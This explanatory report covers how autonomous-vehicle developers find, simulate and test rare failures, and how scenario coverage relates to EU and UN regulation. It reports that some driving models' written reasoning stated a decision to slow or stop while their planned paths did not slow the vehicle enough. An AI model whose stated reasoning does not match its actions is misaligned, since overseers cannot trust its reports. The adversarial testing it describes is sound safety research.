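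An expert, either a person or another program, takes over when F exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls when recent predictions have been wrong, so the expert takes over sooner in unfamiliar places. With β at 0.5, a predicted cost of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.5 give an F of 0.35. The expert would take over if the threshold were 0.3, but not if it were 0.5. The expert's driving then becomes training data.

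Hu and colleagues report fewer safety violations in simulation, on logged driving scenarios and with a small mobile robot. However, their uncertainty term averages the spread that each model gives for its own prediction and ignores how far apart the predictions are. If one model places a pedestrian 2 metres ahead and another places her 6 metres ahead, each with a spread of 0.1 metres, the formula gives an uncertainty of 0.1 metres despite the 4-metre disagreement.

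Text search lets an engineer look for a situation by describing it, without writing a trigger for it in advance. Embacher and colleagues found that it is still unreliable for rare objects.

### Meteor's search for a common cause

Meteor, the Mobileye tool mentioned earlier, uses a language model that can interpret images to turn individual errors into failure classes. According to Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, it first indexes millions of hours of driving. For each clip, the model writes a description of about 120 words, scores features such as visibility and rarity, and records categories such as weather and road type. The index also stores numerical summaries of clips, single frames and objects so software can find similar ones.

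Meteor then analyzes the driving model's errors on its training data. In one example, it generates the hypothesis that the model fails to detect pedestrians when something hides their head or legs. It turns this hypothesis into queries such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood", retrieves matching recordings, and selects the most informative ones.

Next, Meteor runs the driving model on those recordings. If the average error is significantly higher than usual, Meteor accepts the hypothesis and sends the recordings for retraining. Otherwise, it treats the original error as a one-off. When the archive holds too few examples, a companion tool called Genario generates more video examples.

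This test shows that the model does badly on the retrieved scenes, but not that the hypothesis explains why. Partly hidden pedestrians may also be farther away or in darker places. A stronger test would compare them with fully visible pedestrians at the same distance and in the same light. If the model missed both groups equally often, hidden legs would not be the cause, and training on more partly hidden pedestrians might not help.

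Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call their goal of reducing the worst scenario's average error scenario boosting, and write it as:

min over θ of max over s of E[error of model θ on variations of s]

θ is the set of model parameters, and s is a named scenario, such as a fallen motorcyclist facing traffic. Meteor looks for the scenario with the highest average error, and training adjusts θ to reduce that error.

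Averaging within a scenario protects against bad labels. Suppose the model handles all 200 recordings of a scenario correctly, but one is mislabeled. Boosting, an older method, focuses on the individual examples with the largest errors and could distort the model to fit the wrong label. Scenario boosting would focus on another scenario, because the average error over this one is only 0.5%.

However, the scenario with the worst average may be one that no training can fix, such as a pedestrian in fog too thick for any sensor. A developer who followed the goal literally would devote all further training to that scenario. The goal also ignores frequency, so an aeroplane on the road counts as much as a child behind a parked car. A developer would have to weight scenarios by frequency and potential harm, and drop those that training cannot improve.

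Mobileye says that Meteor is designed to ignore "black swan" events, meaning combinations too unusual to recur. The method is plausible, but neither of the company's posts shows how much safer it makes a car. The posts don't give error rates before and after using Meteor, or compare it with simpler ways of choosing recordings.

### Crash reports at the moment of choice

Most driving data shows people driving safely, so it contains few examples of what to avoid. Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for Negative Data*, tried to fill this gap with about 1,400 written crash reports from NHTSA. A language model rewrote each report from the point of view of one of the vehicles. Software then broke each rewritten account into the road, the vehicle's action, the obstacles and the outcome, and did the same for ordinary recordings from nuScenes.

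Patrikar and colleagues' system takes a scene and a proposed action, such as stopping or merging left, and looks up the most similar past cases. It gives these to GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, which classifies the action as unsafe, safe but not what a reasonable driver would do, or reasonable. The system does not retrain a driving model. The researchers compared its answers with human judgements on 1,275 scene-action pairs, 425 in each class.

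| | Reasonable actions recognised | Unsafe actions recognised |
|---|---|---|
| No past cases | 24% | 72% |
| Ordinary driving only | 27% | 68% |
| Ordinary driving and crash reports | 53% | 50% |

The crash reports made the system less cautious. It recognised about twice as many reasonable actions as it did without them, but missed half of the unsafe ones and called 36% of them reasonable. Patrikar and colleagues found that many errors arose when no retrieved report closely matched the scene, and they suggest that the system treated the lack of a matching crash as weak evidence of safety. That inference is dangerous with 1,400 reports, and even a much larger collection would lack rare kinds of crash.

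In another version, the system also proposed alternative actions and looked up cases for each. It still recognised 53% of reasonable actions, and the share of unsafe actions it called reasonable fell to 24%. Patrikar and colleagues describe the work as exploratory and possibly too slow for use on the road. For now it is better suited to searching recordings offline, where wrongly calling an action reasonable can't cause a crash.

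### Objects that raise no alert

Software can calculate a time to collision only for objects it has detected. If perception misses the woman with the bin, the log shows an empty lane, the car doesn't brake and no trigger fires. If she steps back in time, a serious failure looks like routine driving in the log. RefineDrive's simulator similarly can't register a collision with an object missing from its scene.

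Labelling with hindsight can expose some of these misses. Suppose the car first detects the woman at 15 metres. Software can trace her back through the saved recording and find that she was already visible at 40 metres. If the car was travelling at 14 metres a second, it detected her about 1.8 seconds late. The earlier frames, now correctly labelled, become training examples.

A larger offline model can help find a person in a recording even if the car never detected her, because it doesn't have to run in real time and can use frames from before and after each moment. Comparing sensors can also reveal a missed detection, for example when lidar records a solid object where the camera software found nothing.

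Comparing two sensors also gives an estimate of how many people both missed. Suppose camera software finds 900 pedestrians in a set of recordings, lidar software finds 800, and 760 appear in both lists, for a total of 940 different people. If the two miss people independently, the estimated true total is 900 × 800/760, or about 947, so both missed about seven. The estimate doesn't account for people whom both sensors miss for the same reason. If parked vans hid 50 more people from both sensors, neither list would change and the estimate would still be seven.

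All these checks need a saved recording, and triggers discard most of what looks routine, so developers can also keep a random sample. If they check 3,000 random clips and find no missed pedestrians, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than one clip in 1,000 contains such a miss. A sample of this size can reveal common errors, but it would probably not include a miss that occurs in one clip in a million.

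### How far ahead of failure this work reaches

Training on a near miss is reactive if the system's own error caused it, and proactive if the system handled it well. Training on a weakness found by running a new model on old recordings is also proactive. Patrikar and colleagues draw on reports of other vehicles' crashes, which is proactive too.

All of this work starts from a condition that some vehicle has met, which is less of a limit for a very large fleet because it meets rare conditions more often. Mobileye receives daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles. If each drives 10,000 miles a year, together they will meet a condition that occurs once every 10 billion miles about eight times a year. A robotaxi fleet driving two million miles a week would meet it about once every 96 years.

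The larger fleet helps only if its software saves the event and somebody can find it afterwards. Even then, the recording shows what another vehicle did. If a human driver steered around a fallen motorcyclist, the recording doesn't show whether a robotaxi would have steered, braked or driven on, or how the traffic behind would have reacted. The developer has to recreate the scene in a simulator to find out.

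## Simulation and generated training data

After recreating the fallen motorcyclist in a simulator, the developer can test the robotaxi's own software on the scene and repeat the test with a wetter road or a truck close behind. How useful these tests are depends on what the simulator can change and which parts of the software it tests.

### Four kinds of simulator

Edited replay changes some of the road users in a recorded drive. In a student project at Carnegie Mellon University, software adds jaywalkers, stopped vehicles and construction zones to recordings from nuPlan, a public data set, and simulates the result to produce training material. Edits like these change only the list of objects that the planner receives from the simulator. The list gives every object's exact position, so perception is not involved. Engineers can also edit the camera images, as the same project did when it inserted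 pedestrians into the front-camera views of 48 scenes.

In physics-based rendering, engineers build a street from three-dimensional models, and a program such as the open-source simulator CARLA calculates what the car's sensors would record there. Engineers can move anything and change the weather, but someone has to build every object first. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as costly and hard to scale.

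Neural reconstruction fits a three-dimensional model to real recordings, so a computer can show the same street from positions the recording car never occupied. The images look real near the original route but become unrealistic when the simulated route is too different (Waymo, 2026), because the sensors never recorded what the simulator has to show.

A generative world model learns from large amounts of video how scenes look and change. It produces the next camera images, and sometimes lidar data, from the previous ones and from inputs such as a steering command, a map of road users or a text description. It can generate a street that nobody has recorded, but the depth of floodwater may be inconsistent, and cars may not slide on ice as they would on a real road.

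| | What engineers can change | What the driving system receives | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited replay | Road users and obstacles in a recorded drive | Object lists, or edited images | Everything else stays as recorded |
| Physics-based rendering | Anything that someone has modelled | Sensor data or object lists | Building scenes is slow, and images look artificial |
| Neural reconstruction | Viewpoint and traffic in a recorded place | Sensor data | Images fail far from the recorded route, and new weather is difficult |
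| Generative world model | Almost anything that they can describe | Sensor data | Convincing images can be physically wrong |

An object list is enough to reproduce many failures in how a car responds to what it has detected. Waymo's school-bus fault lay in prediction and planning, so a simulated bus with its stop arm out could have triggered it without camera images. But engineers need realistic sensor data to reproduce the failure of Waymo's cars to recognise ramp closure signs, because a list that already contains "closed ramp" skips the recognition step.

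### Finding a one-in-a-million failure

Simulated driving is mostly as uneventful as real driving. Suppose a share r of runs ends in a failure, and a tester makes n plain runs in which conditions occur as often as they do on the road. The estimate of r then has a relative error of:

√((1 − r)/(n × r)) ≈ 1/√(n × r)

Estimating a failure rate with a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If the rate is one in a million, the tester needs about 100 million runs.

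Importance sampling reduces this number by making dangerous conditions more common in the test and correcting for it afterwards. Let x stand for everything that varies between runs, p(x) for its probability on the road and q(x) for its probability in the test. I(x) is 1 if the run ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. Then:

r = Σ p(x) × I(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × I(x)

Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged but turns it into an average over test conditions instead of road conditions. The tester can therefore draw runs from q, weight each failure by p(x)/q(x), add the weights, and divide by the number of runs. This works only if q gives a nonzero probability to every run that could fail on the road.

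Suppose a car fails only when a low sun, a wet road and a pedestrian stepping out coincide. If each independently occurs in one run in 100, the failure rate is one in a million. The tester makes each occur in half of the runs, so one run in eight fails. The tester then weights each failure by (0.01/0.5)³, or 0.000008, which gives the correct rate because an eighth of 0.000008 is one in a million. The estimate's relative error falls to 10% after 700 runs.

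The tester had to know which conditions mattered. Suppose she also makes ten irrelevant conditions occur half the time, when they too normally occur one time in 100. Each one nearly doubles the average squared weight, so she now needs about 670,000 runs. With twenty, she needs more than 500 million, which is more than plain testing requires. Liu and Feng say this exponential growth is why most importance-sampling tests of automated vehicles have covered only simple scenarios.

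A small test can also miss an unrelated fault. If a second fault causes one more failure per million runs, and the tester hasn't made that failure more common, a test of 700 runs will almost certainly miss it. The estimate will stay near one in a million even though the true rate is two in a million.

### Teaching traffic to cause crashes

Adaptive stress testing, which Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues applied to automated vehicles in 2018, searches for the most likely way for a car to fail. A program controls disturbances such as a pedestrian's movements or errors in sensor readings. It receives a reward when the car crashes and a penalty for each unlikely disturbance, so it learns to cause plausible crashes. The search provides examples to study and retrain on, but does not estimate how often the car would crash. It can also find crashes that no driver could have avoided, so a 2019 version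 changed the reward to favour failures in which the car had behaved improperly.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to control the eight vehicles nearest to the car under test. Each vehicle had 33 possible actions every tenth of a second. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, made no progress because almost nothing in the data was relevant to crashes. Their method deleted the non-critical moments, which made up 99.3% of all time steps, and joined the remaining ones together. The network then learned to cause crashes.

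They combined this method with importance sampling to estimate a crash rate. The surrounding vehicles drove as people do, except that selected ones made dangerous moves with a probability the network had learned. In 400-metre runs on a simulated two-lane highway, this raised the crash rate from one in 6.3 million runs to one in 312. They needed an average of 91,000 runs to reach a chosen level of precision, compared with 190 million ordinary runs, which made the test about 2,100 times faster.

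Crashes became 20,000 times as common, but the number of runs needed fell by a much smaller factor because the crashes have unequal weights. Some represent far more real driving than others, so an estimate from about 290 of them is only as precise as one from 30 equally weighted crashes in plain runs.

Feng and colleagues call the result unbiased because it has the same average as plain runs in their model of natural traffic. Making rare behaviour more common will not produce anything real drivers do that the model gives zero probability. The method also tested only the response to traffic, because the surrounding vehicles were virtual even on the test track.

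Later researchers tried to make the search more realistic and flexible. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) rewards an attacking vehicle for creating danger and for driving as a person might. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to build tests that adapt to the vehicle under test. Other work focused on training instead of testing, including the Michigan group's research on near misses and *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026).

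### Invented hazards in real scenes

Searches like these show how a planner responds to a list of vehicles. A different experiment is needed to find out whether a driving model reacts to a hazard in its camera images, and whether edited images can teach it to.

In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) inserted a standing pedestrian, a crossing pedestrian or a stationary car into 4,273 real driving scenes. They placed each object where the recorded car would have hit it 0.5 to 2 seconds later. The edits altered only the pixels of the object and its shadow, so any change in the planned path was a reaction to the object. A standard object detector found the objects in 99.3% of the edited front-camera images.

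Six recent driving models mostly kept driving when a pedestrian was in the way. The best result came from NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian two seconds away, but 62% of its paths still ended in an at-fault collision. Stopping in time need not be difficult. A car moving at 8 metres a second would be 16 metres from the pedestrian and could stop about a metre short by braking at 2.1 metres per second squared. AutoVLA, another of the six, moved its path by an average of less than 5 centimetres in 35% of the scenes with a crossing pedestrian.

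With inserted pedestrians, Alpamayo 1.5 and its successor Alpamayo 2 failed mainly in their response. Their written reasoning usually mentioned the pedestrian and included a decision to slow or stop, but the planned path did not slow the vehicle enough. Wagner and colleagues found the same mismatch between written reasoning and planned path. With stationary cars, the models also failed in perception. Alpamayo 1.5 described the car as stationary in only 33% of cases and Alpamayo 2 in only 24%, and both otherwise tended to treat it as moving traffic.

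Further training on ordinary driving made one model, ReCogDrive, less responsive to inserted cars. Its score on a standard benchmark rose from 84.1 after the first training stage to 86.5 after the second and 90.8 after the third. At low speeds, however, showing it an inserted car raised its share of safe paths by 10.4 percentage points after the first stage, 4.9 after the second and 3.3 after the third.

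Theodoridis and colleagues then retrained the second-stage version on edited scenes. Nobody had recorded the right response to an object that was never there, so they constructed it. They kept the recorded path and applied a constant deceleration of:

a = min(v²/(2d), 8 metres per second squared)

Here v is the car's speed and d is the distance to a point one metre before the object. If the car could not stop in time, the model still learned to brake as hard as possible. In an equal number of edited scenes, the object stood beside the car's path and the correct action was to drive on. Without these, the model might have learned to brake whenever an image showed traces of editing. Unedited scenes made up the remaining third of the training data.

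Training took 276 steps and changed only the part of the model that produces the path. After training, showing the model an inserted object raised the share of safe paths by 41.4 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points before training. The score on ordinary driving fell from 86.2 to 86.0.

The most important test used 308 real scenes in which a nearly stationary vehicle stood 5 to 15 metres ahead. The researchers kept the original images and changed only the speed reported to the model, so that the car appeared to be heading for a collision. The share of safe paths rose from 6.8% to 54.2%. This is good evidence that training on invented hazards can improve the model's response to real images, although almost half of the paths were still unsafe.

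The experiment covers three main types of object and one situation, an obstacle close ahead. Theodoridis and colleagues acknowledge that the inserted objects are not fully photorealistic and that their tests are open-loop, so braking that comes a moment later does not count. The improvement may therefore be larger or smaller in continuous driving. The improvement was in how the model responds, because the part that interprets images did not change.

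### Generated rain, fog and night

Ren and colleagues took labeled clips of real driving and used a world model to generate new versions with rain, snow, fog or darkness. The road and vehicles stayed in the same places, so the original labels still applied. An image-reading model then checked the generated videos for errors such as disappearing objects, and the researchers discarded 3% of them.

They trained a lane detector on 2,000 real clips, with and without the generated versions, and tested it on 2,800 other real clips. They also tried ordinary image filters that imitate rain, fog and night. The table shows each method's better result from two mixtures of real and artificial data. The score combines missed and false lanes, and a perfect score is 1.

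| Real test clips | Real training clips only | With image filters | With generated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.532 | 0.548 | 0.566 |
| Rain | 0.458 | 0.483 | 0.506 |
| Fog | 0.524 | 0.551 | 0.573 |
| Night | 0.547 | 0.563 | 0.581 |

Generated video helped in all conditions, especially in rain and fog, but simple filters achieved about half of each gain with a tiny fraction of the computation.

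Generated video also helped less as real data grew. In fog, it improved the lane score by 9.4% when the detector had 2,000 real clips and by 2.4% when it had 20,000. Ren and colleagues attribute this to saturation and expect more varied videos to help further.

In object detection tests, using more real data improved average precision in fog (maximum 1) more than adding generated video did. With 2,000 real clips, adding generated video raised the score from 0.265 to 0.308. Using 20,000 real clips without generated video raised it to 0.418, and adding generated video to those raised it to 0.442. More generated data wasn't always better. When the detector used six cameras, training on equal amounts of real and generated video lowered its score in fog slightly, from 0.320 to 0.317.

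A detector can learn from these videos what a lane looks like in snow, but they are no use for training a planner on how traffic behaves in snow, because the other drivers still follow the same paths at the same speeds as in the original weather.

### What current world models have demonstrated

Waymo's world model builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied set of videos. Waymo adapted it to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control the simulated car's movements and the layout of the road and its traffic, or change the whole scene with a written description. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

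These are demonstrations, and The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluations. The February 2026 announcement included a scene of a flooded suburban street with floating furniture. In April, a Waymo car drove into the San Antonio flood after detecting the water. Waymo doesn't say whether it had used flood scenes for training, so the accident doesn't prove that the simulator failed, but it does show that generating a hazard and teaching a car how to respond to it are separate achievements.

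NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a general world model meant to supply training data now and entire training environments in the long term. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) adapts the model to driving using about 988,000 recordings and reserves another 91 clips for evaluation. A separate simulator can track the positions of the road and vehicles, which the world model turns into matching lidar data and images from up to 11 cameras. Because these positions are known, engineers know what the perception system should have detected.

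The interactive version generates sensor data in blocks of 0.4 seconds and needs the instructions for a whole block before it starts. If the planner changes course partway through a block, the sensor data doesn't reflect the change until the next one. A car travelling at 14 metres a second covers 5.6 metres during each block. NVIDIA evaluates image quality, how closely the output follows instructions, and speed, but says that separate closed-loop validation is needed to show whether the system is useful for testing a driving system.

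*GAIA-2* (2025), from the British driving-software developer Wayve, describes a model that generates matching views from several cameras and presents it as a way to simulate both common and rare scenes. Wayve makes a stronger claim for its successor, GAIA-3. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the company says that early studies found simulated tests closely mirroring real driving, and that the rate of rejected synthetic tests had fallen fivefold. EVMagz describes the evidence as early internal tests. A close match between simulated tests and real driving would be more relevant to safety than realistic video, but a company's summary of its own tests is not enough to judge whether GAIA-3 achieves it.

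### Measuring the gap between simulated and real data

A simulated image can look right to a person and still affect a perception model differently from a real one. Lidar is especially easy to simulate incorrectly. A lidar sensor takes about a tenth of a second to complete a turn, and a car travelling at 14 metres a second moves 1.4 metres in that time. Ren and colleagues found that ignoring this motion and the exact angles of the sensor's 128 beams produced false points in the data.

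One way to measure the gap between simulation and reality is to reproduce a real recording in the simulator, run the same perception model on both, and compare the individual errors as well as the totals. Suppose a model detects 950 of 1,000 pedestrians in the real recordings and 950 of the same 1,000 in the simulated ones. If it misses the same 50 people in both, the simulator is reproducing the model's weaknesses. If the misses are unrelated, only two or three people will be missed in both, and failures in the simulator will be almost useless for predicting failures on the road.

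Ren and colleagues measured the gap indirectly by training on generated data and testing on real data. This shows whether the data is useful for training, but a simulator that produces useful training data can still give inaccurate safety results. To check those results, a developer has to compare closed-loop measurements, such as how hard the car brakes and how close it comes to other objects, with measurements from the same manoeuvres on a test track.

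*The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald et al., 2026), a Stanford University policy brief, concludes that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging world models in safety-critical uses. It warns of a "visual plausibility trap", in which convincing images hide errors in geometry or physics. Any system trained in such a world learns those errors too. The brief also reports that when Genie 3 came out in 2025, its scenes stayed coherent for only a few minutes. Waymo says that a more efficient version of its own model can sustain longer simulations, but offers only examples as evidence.

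### Can a simulator surprise its makers?

A more basic objection is that a simulator contains only what its makers included or what appeared in its training data. The test car that misjudged its distance from kangaroos would never have met one in a hand-built simulator unless someone had modelled kangaroos, and nobody would have thought to do that without already suspecting the fault.

World models trained on general video collections weaken this objection, because those videos show many things that no robotaxi has encountered. The models also combine familiar elements in new ways, and a search program can try combinations that no engineer would think of.

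ReactBench-AD provides some evidence that learning carries over to new combinations. ReCogDrive's edited training scenes contained people and cars but no animals. When Theodoridis and colleagues tested the retrained model with standing animals in its way, its share of safe paths was 28.1 percentage points higher when it could see them than when it could not. Before retraining, the difference was 0.1 points. They argue that the endless variety of dangerous scenes calls for only a few behaviours, so a developer can teach emergency braking directly and rely on the model to recognise when to use it.

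That argument is strongest when braking is the right response and the model already recognises the hazard. It is weaker when an officer disappears behind traffic and the car must retain the officer's instruction, or when perception misjudges the distance to a kangaroo. A simulator can reveal the distance error only if its kangaroos hop like real ones and its sensor data reproduces the effect that causes the error. Ren and colleagues' results show that generating new weather on familiar roads can help with real weather of the same kind. They did not test a condition missing from both their instructions and the world model's training data. Such a test would be hard to design because the researchers would have to name the condition in order to choose it.

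## Measuring coverage of driving scenarios

Proactive testing usually starts with a list of conditions. A developer breaks the ODD into factors such as weather and road layout, lists the values each factor can take, and records which combinations it has tested. Coverage is the share of the listed conditions in that record, so 100% coverage can result from a short list as well as from thorough testing.

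### Breaking an ODD into factors

ISO 34503, a standard for describing ODDs, sorts conditions into scenery (roads and roadworks), environment (weather and light) and dynamic elements (mainly other road users). DGITM's *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems (ARTS)* (2022), a French government report, similarly proposes building scenarios by combining several descriptive axes.

An invented list for a robotaxi might contain ten factors with five values each:

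| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Road layout | Straight, curve, junction, roundabout, slip road |
| Temporary works | None, lane closure, ramp closure, narrowed lanes, worker directing traffic |
| Weather | Clear, light rain, heavy rain, fog, snow |
| Road surface | Dry, damp, wet, flooded, icy |
| Light | Day, low sun, dusk, lit night, unlit night |
| Nearest road user | Car, truck, motorcyclist, cyclist, pedestrian |
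| What that road user does | Continues, slows, stops, cuts in, crosses |
| Traffic | Empty, light, moderate, dense, queueing |
| Speed limit | 30, 50, 70, 90 or 110 km/h |
| What blocks the view | Nothing, parked van, moving truck, bend, spray |

Ten factors with five possible values each give 5^10, or 9,765,625, combinations. If each combination took a minute to simulate, 1,000 computers would finish in about a week. With twenty such factors, the same computers would need about 181,000 years.

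The choice of values also matters. If the developer left "damp" out of the road surface row, the list would have the same gap between dry and wet roads as the training data in Koopman's example. If nobody had tested on damp roads, leaving them off the list would also raise the coverage figure.

### A lane closure at night in rain

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines a scenario as a sequence or combination of situations used to assess safety requirements. Engineers commonly describe scenarios at three levels of detail.

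A functional scenario describes a driving situation in ordinary words. For example, a car on a freeway at night in rain approaches roadworks that close its lane, and has to merge into the next lane or stop. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and their ranges. A concrete scenario fixes one value for each parameter, so a simulator or track crew can run it.

| Parameter | Range in the logical scenario | One concrete scenario |
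|---|---|---|
| Car's speed | 15 to 30 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Rainfall | 1 to 20 mm an hour | 8 mm an hour |
| Street lighting | On or off | Off |
| Distance between cones | 5 to 20 m | 12 m |
| Distance at which the first cone comes into view | 40 to 200 m | 90 m |
| Gap between vehicles in the next lane | 10 to 80 m | 20 m |
| Worker near the cones | Present or absent | Absent |

In the concrete scenario, the gap is too small for a safe merge, so the car has to stop. It travels 12.5 metres during a half-second delay, which leaves 77.5 metres for braking. It must then decelerate at 25²/(2 × 77.5), or about 4 metres per second squared. That is hard braking, but usually possible on wet tarmac.

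If the first cone came into view at 60 metres, the car would have to brake at about 6.6 metres per second squared. A wet road may not allow this, in which case the car would have to approach more slowly. The most informative tests lie between these two cases, where a small change in distance can make a safe speed dangerous. A tester who chose distances evenly from the whole range would put fewer than one test in five between 60 and 90 metres.

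If the simulator supplies the cones as an object list, the test leaves out perception.

### Testing every pair of values

A test-track crew can't run millions of combinations of conditions. Pairwise testing reduces the number by assuming that most faults depend on no more than two conditions, such as a lane closure and heavy rain. The tester then needs a covering array, a set of tests that includes every pair of values from any two factors at least once.

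Ten factors form 45 pairs. Each factor has five values, so each pair has 25 combinations of values, and the array has to cover 45 × 25 = 1,125 value pairs. One test sets a value for all ten factors and covers 45 value pairs, so the tester needs at least 1,125/45 = 25 tests.

Twenty-five tests would be enough only if no pair of values appeared twice, which is impossible with ten factors. Each value would have to appear in exactly five tests, so any given test would share its road layout with four others, its weather with four others, and so on. No other test could share two values with it, because that pair would then appear twice. Each factor therefore needs its own four tests out of the other 24, so there can be at most six factors.

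A 25-test array exists for six factors, and a tester can extend it to ten by using it twice. Some factors share a column in the first copy, so their values always match there, and the tester gives those factors different columns in the second copy. The resulting 50 tests cover every pair. With a suitable choice of columns, five tests in the second copy give all ten factors matching values. The tester can delete those five because the first copy already covers their pairs. The smallest array for ten factors therefore has between 26 and 45 tests.

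Real lists also contain impossible pairs, such as heavy rain on a dry, uncovered road. The software that builds the array must leave these out and still cover the other pairs that would have been in the same test.

A pairwise suite misses most combinations of three or more conditions. Ten factors with five values each have 15,000 three-way combinations, and 45 tests can cover at most 5,400 of them, or 36%. Suppose a car enters a closed lane only on an unlit night in heavy rain when a moving truck hides the cones. That fault depends on four factors having particular values, and 45 tests can cover at most 7% of the four-way combinations. Covering every three-way combination would take at least 125 tests, and every four-way combination at least 625.

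The order of events can matter as much as the combination. The invented list includes a worker directing traffic and a moving truck that blocks the view, so a pairwise suite would include a test with both. But a car that forgets a signal once it can't see the person giving it would fail that test only if the worker signaled before the truck blocked the view. If the truck hid the worker from the start, the car would pass without its memory being tested.

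### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448 is the international standard on the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. It covers hazards that arise because the design isn't good enough for the situation, even though nothing has broken, as when a working camera and its software fail to detect a pedestrian. It also covers foreseeable misuse. Malfunctioning electronics and software fall under ISO 26262. The European Commission's regulation uses a similar idea called operational safety, and gives missed detections, fog and low sunlight as examples.

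ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the system behaves safely in them:

| | Known to the developer | Unknown to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | A daytime lane closure that the car has handled in tests | An untested carnival procession that the car would handle |
| Unsafe | A flooded road, once tests show that the car drives into it | Kangaroos, before anyone found that the car misjudged their distance |

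For a known unsafe scenario, the developer changes the system or restricts its operational design domain, then tests again. Unknown unsafe scenarios are harder, because the developer has to find them before dealing with them. Engineers can look for weaknesses in each sensor and algorithm, search in simulation, and drive on real roads.

No search can show that the unknown unsafe part is empty, so the developer argues that its remaining risk is small enough. The argument starts with an acceptance criterion, which limits the rate of harm. The EU rules give the example of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) stress in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* that this figure is only indicative and that manufacturers may justify another measure.

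By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that it meets that limit. A fleet driving two million miles a week at an average of 25 mph would take just over seven years to log those hours.

The developer can shorten this by counting dangerous behaviour instead of deaths. Suppose one in ten wrong entries into a closed lane puts somebody in the car's path, half of those end in a collision, and one in 50 collisions is fatal. One wrong entry in 1,000 would then cause a death. The limit becomes one wrong entry per 10,000 hours, and 30,000 hours without a wrong entry would support it. The same fleet drives that many hours in under three days.

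However, this calculation allows wrong lane entries to account for the entire limit. If 100 kinds of dangerous behaviour shared it equally, the requirement would rise to 3 million hours, or about nine months. The three fractions are also estimates, and an error in any of them changes the required hours in proportion. If those hours contained few lane closures, they would be poor evidence about closures anywhere else. The Good-Turing estimate can provide a separate check on how often new kinds of event still appear.

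UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped write, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that links each safety claim to evidence. It lists many hazards and common mistakes for developers to consider, but sets no pass mark for road performance. Developers must also monitor whether their claims remain true after release. If a developer claims that its cars stay out of closed lanes, a car that enters one is evidence against the claim even if it hits nothing.

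The ISO 34500 series deals more directly with scenarios. ISO 34502 groups dangerous scenarios by whether they disturb perception, surrounding traffic, or control of the vehicle. At the lane closure, glare from a wet road disturbs perception, a truck closing the gap is a traffic disturbance, and a slippery surface affects control. This grouping helps a developer avoid counting a planning test as evidence about perception. According to BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, the standard applies only to limited-access highways and excludes misuse, cybersecurity and how people interact with the system.

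### What regulators require in December 2026

EU Regulation 2022/1426 already requires scenario evidence for fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes between hubs, and in automated valet parking. Manufacturers must describe in their applications how they selected nominal, critical, and failure scenarios. Nominal scenarios are foreseeable and not critical, critical scenarios involve edge cases or weaknesses that lead to emergency operation, and failure scenarios involve faulty components. In a 2026 amendment, the European Commission made safety validation through selected scenarios a condition for approving valet-parking vehicles in unlimited numbers.

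The EU text's example of edge cases, conditions with an "exceptionally low probability of occurrence", is narrower than Koopman's definition. A manufacturer that looked for difficult cases only among rare events could overlook people in high-visibility vests, unless its nominal scenarios included them.

The UN forum adopted two matching texts with different legal status in June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*, an AFP report, quotes a UN official who expects the regulation to take effect in January 2027.

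The second text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, falls under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States and China. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that after a vote in favour, each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of such a text. A country that decides it can't do so must give its reasons in writing.

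GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the main requirements for manufacturers: a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after release, and evidence from simulation, track tests and road tests. Japan's representative explained that both drafts rely more on these requirements than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026).

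The UN texts therefore leave assessors to judge whether a manufacturer has covered enough scenarios. The European Commission proposed guidance on this in April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). Assessors would consider the operating environment, the car's behavioural skills, the types of scenario and the rules of the road together, because none of these alone can document coverage reliably. A related proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would let assessors run confirmatory tests inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. The UN working party was still considering the guidance in September.

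In the United States, the June vote did not by itself create a duty for manufacturers. NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft in January 2026, including on possible conflicts with US safety standards and effects on innovation. The agency already collects crash reports under an existing order, but these are not evidence of scenario coverage.

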